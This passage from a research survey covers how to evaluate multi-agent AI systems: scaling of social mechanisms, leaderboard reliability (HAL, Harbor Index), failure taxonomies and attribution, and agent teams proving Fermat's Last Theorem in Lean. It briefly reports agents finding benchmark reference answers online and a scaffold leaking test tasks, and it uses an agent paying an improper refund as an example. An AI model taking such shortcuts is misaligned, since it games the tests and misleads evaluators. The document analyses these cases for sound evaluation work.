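In other cases, small groups are a good guide to large ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how an agent's chance of adopting an opinion depends on how many others hold it. The relationship had the same form in groups of 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 agents, and the majority's influence was about as strong in the larger groups, or slightly stronger.

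Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, offer a way to tell such cases apart before paying for a large simulation. They write the effect of a social mechanism, such as gossip about cheats, in a population of N agents as

E(N) = Σ qⱼ(N) Δⱼ(N) + interactions

where *j* stands for a route by which the mechanism reaches agents, qⱼ for the share of decisions it reaches, and Δⱼ for how much it changes a decision when it does. Testers can often calculate q from the simulation's code and measure Δ by giving agents one decision at a time. If a cheated agent warns four others, everyone else in a group of five hears about it, but in a group of 5,000 fewer than one in a thousand do.

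When the population grew a hundredfold in one of Wu and Xiao's simulations, which used fixed rules instead of language models, the share of decisions that gossip reached fell from 75% to 1.3%. A public record still reached about 93% of decisions and had an effect of −0.48 on the outcome they measured, or about −0.52 for each decision reached. At that rate, gossip in the large population should have an effect of only −0.007, and its effect did almost vanish. In a test with language models, gossip led to ten punishments in a group of 8 but reached none of 945 decisions in a group of 64.

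The same calculation applies to safety tests. Reputation may keep agents honest in a group of eight but fail in a market of thousands that has no public record. Size is not the only factor, because some large groups share their information. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a team may resemble a small group with a public record more than an open market.

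Wu and Xiao's method works only if the tester knows all the routes and the agents' responses stay stable. In their tests, the share of agents that gave money to a partner they knew nothing about rose from about 60% to 93% within days, under the same model name. Responses can also depend on how information is presented. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that changes to the design of a simulated society altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while presenting the same information differently altered it in 8 of 71. Most of this sensitivity is reasonable, since agents should respond to different circumstances. But in one case, swapping the order of two listed actions reduced cooperation by 58 points.

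Time and money limit how many population sizes testers can try. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), one run of a society of 1,000 agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. The paper proposes replacing each agent with a simple formula fitted to a small number of the model's answers. Flint and colleagues simulated their largest populations in a similar way, by recording the model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history and then sampling from those probabilities. This method is practical when agents choose between two words, but agents that write software have far too many possible histories.

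Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a failure rate of 2% and a factor of five, an organisation would plan for a rate of 10%. If the simulation produces no failures, however, the result is zero whatever the factor. Sixty runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of about 5%, so a careful tester would multiply 5% by the factor instead and plan for 25%.

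The right factor depends on how simulated groups compare with real ones, and Hammond and colleagues called for studies of this comparison. A company whose employees' agents share a queue for merging code could already run such a study. It could check how often the agents merge important changes first and compare the result with the 19% to 49% agreement that Paliskara and colleagues found in their simulated teams.

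## What leaderboard data show about models and scaffolds

Leaderboards cover many more models and scaffolds than the controlled experiments do, and some publish the outcome of every task. Unlike the experiments, they weren't designed to run every model in every scaffold. But if the same model appears in several scaffolds, and the same scaffold with several models, a statistician can still estimate how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the scores.

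### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A team at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to make such comparisons possible. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. Each entry pairs one model with one scaffold. HAL's software connects scaffolds to benchmarks through one small interface and records the tokens, price and full trace of every run. In earlier published work, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of these models in the same scaffold.

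HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the *Pareto frontier*, the systems that no other system beats for the same money or less. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The models are old now, but the result shows that a ranking by accuracy alone can hide a large difference in cost.

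On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, GPT-5 in the scaffold SeeAct cost $171, and Claude Sonnet 4 in the scaffold BrowserUse cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so it is unclear from this comparison how much each contributed to the ninefold difference in cost. In the wider results, Claude models were more accurate in BrowserUse and OpenAI's models were more accurate in SeeAct, so the scaffold's effect on accuracy depended on the model.

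Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds each written for a single benchmark with a generalist scaffold of their own. The specialized scaffolds did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software repairs. The generalist scaffold was usually cheaper.

Kapoor and colleagues used language models to search the traces for shortcuts and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases, agents had found a benchmark's reference answers online. The search also showed that a scaffold from the official repository of τ-bench Airline, a customer-service test, included actual test tasks in its worked examples. They dropped the scaffold from their analysis, but on a leaderboard without traces it could have been mistaken for a good one.

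Princeton University's *HAL* website now records 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding new models and declared CORE-Bench solved. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, the specialist scaffold that had won those 9 comparisons, especially after the team corrected a few grading errors. CORE-Agent had suited earlier models but apparently limited the performance of newer ones.

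### Terminal-Bench and the Harbor Index

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and each system attempts every task five times. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the benchmark's leaderboard when it listed 101 systems in 23 scaffolds, far more scaffolds than any HAL benchmark has. About half of those systems were added in the three and a half months after the benchmark launched in October 2025. Harbor Hub, a site for sharing test tasks, now lists version 2.1, which also has 89 tasks, and Artificial Analysis already uses version 4.0.

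For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format. Connecting 22 agents to 80 benchmarks takes 1,760 pieces of software if each pair is connected separately. With a common format it takes 102, one for each agent and one for each benchmark. The researchers used the format to run eight models on 54 benchmarks. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a general-purpose scaffold, and in its own developer's scaffold.

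Adjusted for benchmark difficulty, the models' average scores spanned 45 percentage points and the scaffolds' spanned 9. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model matters more. However, their models ranged from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four scaffolds were competent. The controlled experiments had the same problem, since which factor looked more important depended largely on the options chosen. The leaderboard analysis also gives each scaffold a single average effect, which hides interactions.

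The Harbor Index contains 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, chosen from a pool of 6,627. Shi and colleagues kept the 1,311 tasks on which three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 runs. A language model and then human reviewers removed tasks that were hard only because they were broken, and reviewers repaired some of the rest. The human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. One software task, for example, checked for exact log messages that were not in the instructions.

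The best of 18 configurations, GPT-5.5 in Codex, solved 28.0% of the tasks. Harbor's release post gives 25.6%, a difference of two tasks. Stronger models have come out since, and Harbor Hub's *harbor-index* page lists a revised version with 80 tasks.

The three strongest models scored higher in their own developers' scaffolds than in Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, scoring 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. The other six models ran in Claude Code, which was not built by their developers, and averaged 5.1% there and 5.9% in Terminus-2. One would expect this pattern if developers fit models and scaffolds to each other, but the gaps are small. The largest amounts to seven tasks, and none of the differences is statistically significant in the release post's version of the data.

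Changing the scaffold had a more visible effect on *which* tasks a model solved. In Harbor's data, GPT-5.5 solved 26 tasks in at least one of its two scaffolds, but only 11 of those (42%) in both. For the six weaker models together, the share was 9%. Some of this low overlap is probably due to chance. If a model had a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, two runs in the same scaffold would both succeed 4% of the time and at least one would succeed 36% of the time, an overlap of only 11%. To measure the scaffold's effect, testers would also need to repeat runs in one scaffold and compare their overlap with the overlap between scaffolds.

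One clear cause is that Terminus-2 works only with text. Of the tasks that a model solved in just one of the two scaffolds, 13 required looking at an image, and only one of those was solved in Terminus-2. The remaining tasks split 37 to 39 between the scaffolds. The scaffold mattered when it lacked something the task needed, as in several of the controlled experiments.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

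Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, gives a more systematic way to separate the effects of models from those of scaffolds. In an oral exam where several examiners put the same questions to every candidate, hard questions and strict examiners lower everyone's marks but leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking shifts if one candidate does unusually well on a particular question or with a particular examiner. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Michael Hardy and colleagues apply the theory to leaderboards, with models as the candidates, tasks as the questions and scaffolds as the examiners.

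The reliability of a ranking of models on one benchmark is

R_model = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS/n_S + V_res/(n_T × n_S))

where

- V_M is the variance between models in average ability, over all tasks and scaffolds of the kind tested;
- V_MT is the variance from the interaction between models and tasks, meaning that some models are unusually good or bad at some tasks;
- V_MS is the variance from the interaction between models and scaffolds;
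- V_res is all remaining variance, including chance differences between runs;
- n_T is the number of tasks, and n_S is the number of scaffolds in which each model runs.

R_model, which lies between 0 and 1, equals the squared correlation between models' scores on the test and the average scores they would get over all such tasks and scaffolds.

Suppose V_M is 0.6, V_MT is 0.8, V_MS is 0.4 and V_res is 3.3, all invented values. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the three error terms are 0.8/50 = 0.016, 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 3.3/100 = 0.033. The reliability is then 0.6/0.849, or 0.71.

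| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.745 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.75 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.78 |

Using ten times as many tasks barely raises the reliability, because the largest error term, V_MS/n_S, doesn't depend on the number of tasks. That term stays at 0.2, which keeps the reliability below 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Spreading the original 100 runs over four scaffolds instead of two raises the reliability more than adding any number of tasks would.

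A company that plans to buy a finished system has a different question. It doesn't mind if a model does well only because it suits its scaffold, since it will get both. For a ranking of whole systems, scaffold differences therefore count as part of what the test is supposed to measure:

R_system = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_res)/n_T)

Let V_S = 0.5 be the variance between scaffolds in average performance, and V_ST = 0.9 the variance from the interaction between scaffolds and tasks. With 50 tasks, the reliability is 1.5/1.6, or 0.94. The same results can therefore be used to rank systems very well but the models inside them only moderately well.

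Hardy and colleagues add a measure of how far two scaffolds agree about the order of the models, which they call *inter-scaffold reliability*:

R_scaffolds = (V_M + V_MT/n_T) / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS + V_res/n_T)

In the invented example, the ratio is 0.616/1.082, or 0.57. The numerator includes V_MT because both scaffolds are tested on the same tasks, so a selection of tasks that happens to favor or disadvantage a model shifts its score in the same direction with both scaffolds.

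All these variances are measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 80%. The scale suits pass-or-fail results, but it makes differences between very weak systems look larger than they do on a leaderboard.

### Reliable rankings of systems, unreliable rankings of models

The study uses 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks come from HAL and account for 29,923 of the runs. Hardy and colleagues made separate estimates for each of these nine, and the table gives the medians of those estimates. The other 13 come from the Harbor Index and have only a few tasks each, so the study uses them only to check one result about pooling benchmarks.

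| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
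| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliability between 0.935 and 0.994. Reliability for ranking the underlying models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited tasks would raise it by at most 0.097, the gain on τ-bench Airline. USACO and Online Mind2Web have the most tasks but are among the worst at ranking models, while CORE-Bench Hard is the best with only 45 tasks.

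Inter-scaffold reliability ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The low value fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that Claude models did better with one Online Mind2Web scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with the other. But the 95% interval for that value runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true agreement could be anywhere from near zero to moderate.

Some of the other estimates rest on even less data. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models make up 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. One model provides almost no evidence about whether scaffolds change the order of models, and the estimate of 0.375 depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models ran in both. SciCode's high value also calls for caution because every model scored below 10% there, so the ranking depends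 on a handful of successes that the log-odds scale magnifies.

Leaked test tasks may have distorted the τ-bench figures. Hardy and colleagues list a few-shot scaffold among the three for that benchmark. If the runs with that scaffold are the ones Kapoor and colleagues discarded, part of the apparent scaffold effect comes from the leak.

A ranking can also be reliable when the scores behind it are not. If a new set of tasks is harder for every system, the order stays the same but all the scores fall. This matters to a regulator or company that sets a threshold score, such as 80%, for releasing a system. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the scores are less reliable than the rankings on all nine benchmarks, with reliability close to zero on several. They advise against using HAL's scores for such decisions.

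### Pooling benchmarks

A tester who wants to rank models on agent tasks in general can spread the tasks over many benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise the ranking's reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The published variances show where the gain comes from. They are roughly 0.61 for models, 0.27 for the interaction of models with benchmarks, 0.13 for models with scaffolds and 0.30 for all three together. With one benchmark, one scaffold and a great many tasks, the reliability is

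0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30) = 0.47

With nine benchmarks, the terms that involve benchmarks shrink to a ninth of their size:

0.61 / (0.61 + 0.03 + 0.13 + 0.03) = 0.76

These values are slightly above the published projections because they ignore the error from having a limited number of tasks. The term for models and scaffolds is now the largest source of error, and pooling benchmarks cannot reduce it. By the same arithmetic, running each model in three scaffolds on all nine benchmarks would give about 0.88.

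Pooling also saves money, because each benchmark then needs fewer tasks. The full set of HAL runs costs more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of 0.71.

As a check, they compared their adjusted estimates of model ability with four other leaderboards. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.79 for the adjusted estimates and 0.46 for the models' plain mean scores on HAL. The adjusted estimates agreed more closely with all four leaderboards, but each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive.

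The projection of 0.75 also depends on the particular models and benchmarks in the data. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the reliability more than removing any other benchmark, and most of the information from CORE-Bench Hard came from runs in CORE-Agent. Princeton has since declared CORE-Bench Hard solved, so it can no longer do much to separate the best current systems. New models may also be closer in ability than those in the data, which would reduce V_M and lower reliability even if the test stayed the same.

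### How far testers can cut the tasks

Ndzomga looked for a small set of tasks that would rank new systems in the same order as the full benchmark. The selection rule is to keep only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier systems solved. A task that every system passes or every system fails cannot help rank them. In a simple version of item response theory, a task's information about a system is p(1 − p), where p is the system's chance of success. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and 0.09 at 10%.

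The rule removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks. To test whether the rankings would hold with a different scaffold, Ndzomga chose the tasks using results from all scaffolds but one, then ranked the systems in the remaining scaffold. The rank correlation with the full benchmark averaged 0.93. On Terminal-Bench, ranking systems on 39 of the 89 tasks gave a correlation of 0.98. The shorter sets save about $450 of the roughly $800 it costs to test one system on the HAL benchmarks in the study.

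Predictions of the full scores were less reliable. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the tasks explained 90% of the variance in scores when Ndzomga withheld one system at a time, but 65% when a whole scaffold was withheld. Ndzomga attributes the drop largely to the change of scaffold, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was only 54% when a random fifth of the systems was withheld.

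The rank correlations are high partly because the short set is a subset of the full one, so both rankings use some of the same runs. On Terminal-Bench, a random choice of the same number of tasks preserved the ranking as well as the selection rule did. The rule had a clear advantage on some smaller leaderboards, such as CORE-Bench Hard, where its rank correlation averaged 0.90, compared with 0.78 for random choices. It didn't work for SciCode, which had only four tasks of medium difficulty.

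These results are for whole systems. They are consistent with the finding that HAL ranks systems reliably, but they do not show that the *models* would rank in the same order with a different scaffold.

Choosing the hardest tasks was by far the worst method, with an average correlation of 0.64. This is a drawback for the Harbor Index, which selects hard tasks so that models have room to improve. Six of its nine models scored below 10% in both scaffolds. Each task is worth 1.2 points, so one or two lucky runs could change the order of these six models. The index is therefore more useful for following the best systems than for comparing weaker ones.

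Ndzomga's rule has the opposite weakness when someone adds a new kind of component. If no earlier system could read images, every task that requires vision has a pass rate near zero, and the rule removes them all. A new system with vision would then get no credit for its main advantage. Ndzomga recommends occasionally running the full benchmark and selecting tasks again after a large jump in ability. For a composite system, doing the same would be sensible whenever a developer adds a component that earlier systems lacked.

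### Missing combinations and chosen entries

Hardy and colleagues' data cover 54 models, with a model run at two levels of reasoning effort counted as two. The nine HAL benchmarks are paired with scaffolds in 21 combinations. Running every model in every combination would give 1,134 entries; the data contain 287, about a quarter. The statistical model can still connect the results because nine models appear on every benchmark and one scaffold appears on eight. But 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell whether one of these scaffolds is good in general or merely suits its benchmark.

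The formulas treat the scaffolds as a random sample from a larger population, but most benchmarks in HAL have a generalist scaffold and one or two specialists. The estimates therefore reflect the difference between these two types more than the variation among scaffolds a developer might choose today. Two or three scaffolds are also too few to estimate a variance precisely.

The missing entries aren't random either. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. On leaderboards that accept outside entries, developers may submit only the combinations that work well. Suppose scaffold X appears only with strong models and averages 60%, while scaffold Y appears only with weaker ones and averages 45%. If no model appears with both scaffolds, the 15-point gap could come entirely from the models, entirely from the scaffolds or from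 both, and more entries with the same pairings would not show which.

### Comparison with the controlled experiments

The experiments support the finding that changing the scaffold can change how models rank. In MASEval's controlled test, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini swapped ranks when the scaffold changed, much as the Claude and OpenAI models did on HAL's web tasks. The leaderboard data and the experiments both suggest that the effect is large on some benchmarks and small on others.

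We cannot tell from leaderboards whether models or scaffolds matter more overall. In Hardy and colleagues' pooled analysis, the standard deviation was 0.78 for models and 0.79 for scaffolds, but the 95% interval for scaffolds ran from 0.06 to 1.74. That range is compatible both with MASEval's finding that the two matter about equally among similar models and with the much smaller scaffold effect that Shi and colleagues found among very unequal models.

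The leaderboards do add evidence about individual tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that tasks interact more strongly with scaffolds than with models. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks a system solves while leaving its total score about the same. Their estimate is better evidence than the overlap between two runs of one model, because it uses tasks that many models attempted in the same scaffold.

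The ceilings on reliability and the gains from pooling are projections from estimated variances, and the experiments have not tested them. The scaffold variances are the least certain of these estimates. Testers could check the projections on Online Mind2Web by running the same dozen models in ten scaffolds instead of two. The published medians imply that this would raise the ceiling from 0.15 to roughly 0.5. If two separate groups of five scaffolds ranked the models in nearly the same order, the current estimate would be too pessimistic.

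## What failure logs and reports of large agent teams show

Leaderboards and experiments count failures, but finding out why a system failed requires reading its traces. Some researchers sort the failures into types, and others try to identify the component and step that caused each one. Reports of very large agent teams instead describe in detail how one system succeeded.

### Types of failure

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, is a common starting point. It is based on six expert annotators' study of traces from seven agent-team frameworks on more than 200 tasks, and it sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. The first group is problems with the system's design, such as an agent disobeying the task specification or repeating steps. The second is misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another has told it. The third is failures to verify the result.

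The annotators' agreement was high. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance would produce, was 0.88. But they had refined the categories through repeated tests of agreement, so people who have only the written definitions may agree less. MAST's makers also had a language model label traces. According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses the taxonomy, the model's labels were 94% accurate against the experts', with a κ of 0.77. Since

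κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

the two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%. Most failure modes are presumably absent from most traces, so a labeller who rarely reports anything would usually match the experts.

How often each type of failure occurs depends on the system and the task. *Ask Your Advisor* studies agents that can consult a stronger model. On software repairs, verification failures were common in every version of the system, and the agent also often ignored the advice when something else decided when it should consult. On a customer-service benchmark, failures between agents were less prominent. A single agent can't have failures between agents, so a team may have more of them even if it solves more tasks. The labels describe which kinds of failure remain, and *Ask Your Advisor* does not treat them as causes.

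MAST also leaves out many failures that developers encounter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures from research papers and from GitHub, where programmers report and fix faults, into 65 types. Of the GitHub failures, 63% belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. That figure is rough. When the researchers checked 50 failures individually, they judged 39 to be outside MAST, while their mapping of types had put 33 outside. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 (κ of about 0.32).

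Open groups of agents with different owners need their own failure categories. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. If each agent has a private context, some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot occur. New ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another has an ability it needs.

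### Naming the agent and the step

To repair a system, a developer needs to know where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for locating such errors. It has 184 failed runs, some from teams that an algorithm assembled for a single question and the rest from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

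Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the exact step most often when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but its accuracy was still only 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. For the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy at finding the step was close to zero.

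Results have improved a great deal since then. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model works out which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their effects through these dependencies, and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one Who&When case, a web agent fetched a film ranking at step 12, an assistant compared two rankings at step 16, and at step 19 the team answered that the rankings had five films in common, when they had six. The fetched table was correct, but the assistant had overlooked *Demon Slayer*, so DeFA picked step 16, as the experts had.

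The table compares DeFA with Zhang and colleagues' three methods, all using the model GLM-5.2. Deng and colleagues took 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark. The figures are percentages.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within 3 steps | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| One step at a time | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
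| Repeated halving of the log | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

On Who&When, DeFA finds the exact step where the failure occurred almost three times as often as the same model reading the whole log. If an answer within three steps counts as correct, DeFA leads by only 3 points. A developer who reads the surrounding steps anyway therefore gains less than the exact-step figures suggest. The looser measure is also easy to satisfy on this benchmark, because the automatically assembled teams never took more than ten steps.

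Who&When Pro is much easier. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so the cause of each failure is known without expert opinion. But GLM-5.2, reading the whole log, finds 70% of the inserted errors and only 18% of the natural ones. An inserted error may stand out in an otherwise sound run, while in natural failures several agents often make mistakes. DeFA's 80% is therefore weak evidence that it can explain the failures developers face.

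Incomplete logs also make failures harder to trace. Who&When's logs record each agent's output but not its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, judged that developers could not reliably attribute failures from such logs in at least 21% of the cases. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark with complete traces of 220 failures. An agent that could search these traces identified the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it scored 54% and 17%. Developers can avoid this loss by recording every component's input.

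Identifying which agent caused a failure may not always need a large model. In *CoEvo-RSI*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model while also adapting its scaffold. On TraceElephant, the model's accuracy at naming the responsible agent was 14 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

### Why blame is hard to assign

These benchmarks define blame differently, so someone who understood a trace perfectly could still get a low score. Suppose the research assistant's drafting model invents a battery price at step 5, and the checker lets it through at step 7. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success, which is step 5. Chen and colleagues blame the point at which failure became inevitable, which is step 7, because the run could still recover until the checker missed the error. Step 5 is the more useful answer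 for improving the drafting model, and step 7 for improving the checker.

Another problem with Zhang and colleagues' definition is that, read literally, it makes the first mistake in a run decisive even if that mistake was harmless. When they imagine correcting a step, they assume the later steps become correct too, and those correct later steps would rescue the run. In practice, their annotators picked the most severe mistake, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity can be subjective.

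Some failures also need two errors, as the battery example does. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, shows that testing one step at a time misleads in such cases. Correcting either the invented price or the missed check would have saved the run, so each looks fully responsible, and the blame adds up to 200%. If the tester lets the other step run again while examining one of them, and that step usually goes right, each looks almost blameless. (Shapley values would give each half the blame.)

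Experts often disagree about what went wrong in the same trace. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts examined 289 runs and marked every step they thought had led to a failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% by just one. Analysts may reasonably differ over, for example, whether an agent should have searched the web before it wrote any code. Some of the disagreement could also reflect how strict each expert was, because they could mark any number of steps.

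In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at attribution because benchmarks accepted only one answer. When they compared the models' rankings of suspicious steps with the experts' rankings, the models did much better than chance. But single-answer scoring can't be the whole explanation, because DeFA raised accuracy on Who&When's single answers from 18% to 53% with the same model. Much of the earlier weakness therefore came from the attribution method.

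### Running a step again

A tester can check by experiment which step caused a failure. In Shah's method, the tester restarts a failed run many times from a chosen step, lets the agent decide again, and counts how often the run still fails. Suppose a customer-support agent looks up an order, decides to give an improper refund, and pays it, and that it makes this decision 40% of the time. Restarting from the payment fails every time, because the payment only carries out the decision. Restarting from the decision fails 40% of the time, but so does restarting from the lookup, since the agent then makes the decision again. Shah therefore blames the latest step from which a restart can still change the outcome, which here is the decision. Under the same rule, the checker in the battery example would be to blame if it sometimes catches the error on a second try.

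Shah checked the method against known causes only in small artificial models. Long runs would take a lot of compute, since 20 restarts from each step of a 50-step run make 1,000 partial runs. The method also requires simulated tools, because with real ones each restart might issue another refund. Chen and colleagues tried a version with fewer restarts, in which an agent reruns the system only from the steps it suspects. This raised accuracy at identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%.

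A more practical test is whether a diagnosis helps improve the system. This test does not require experts to agree on what caused a failure. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into reusable skills for an agent. Accuracy on further tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual process.

Failed runs alone can't show that a behavior causes failure, because it may be just as common in successful runs. If agents repeat steps in 60% of failed runs and 58% of successful ones, stopping the repetition may prevent few failures. Who&When includes only failures. Chen and colleagues collected 380 traces to obtain their 220 failures, and the other 160 are the comparison group needed to test for causes.

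### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Much of the evidence about the largest agent teams comes from reports of single projects, because these teams are too expensive to run hundreds of times. Two of these reports concern Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, including those that mathematicians normally skip.

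Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof in September 2026. Several early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the statements to be proved, stores statements and proofs in separate files, and lets agents search for results they can reuse. Martin and four colleagues at Anthropic report that the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in November worked without Prove2Me.

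| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | Shared database and code repository |
| Direction during the run | Occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |
| Special material supplied in November | – | 59 milestones, definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, 47 proved lemmas |
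| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The November team was about nine times as fast and used a third of the output tokens. At least five things had changed: the model, the number of agents, the scaffold, the human direction and the starting material. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from using 1,000 agents. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and these projects cover two of them.

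The starting material may have helped a lot. It included 47 lemmas (proved intermediate results) from the September project. They are a tiny fraction of the 30,300 theorems that project proved, but they could have saved days of work if they were among the hardest. The milestones also gave the team a way to divide the proof. The shorter proof could be due to this help, a better model, or both.

The effect of human direction is just as hard to judge. Tianyi Peng, the researcher in September, mostly stayed out of the mathematics and made remarks like saying that one concept "sounds high priority". The absence of such remarks might have made almost no difference to the November team, or a few of them might have kept the September team from working on the wrong part for days.

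The evidence about Prove2Me is somewhat better, because agents in the September project failed without it and then succeeded with it. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory where Peng and others designed the platform, also stresses this contrast. But the successful attempt came later and reused work from the failed ones, which supplied about 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof. The November result also doesn't show that agents no longer need such structure, because those agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work, and the list of milestones did part of the job of Prove2Me's graph.

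The number of agents is also a poor guide to the amount of work. In November each agent wrote about 2 million tokens on average. If 50 agents worked in September, each wrote an average of about 120 million. The count can depend on what the developer calls an agent. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents used nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, to write a compiler that can build the Linux operating system. Someone who counted each session as an agent would report nearly 2,000 agents for the same project.

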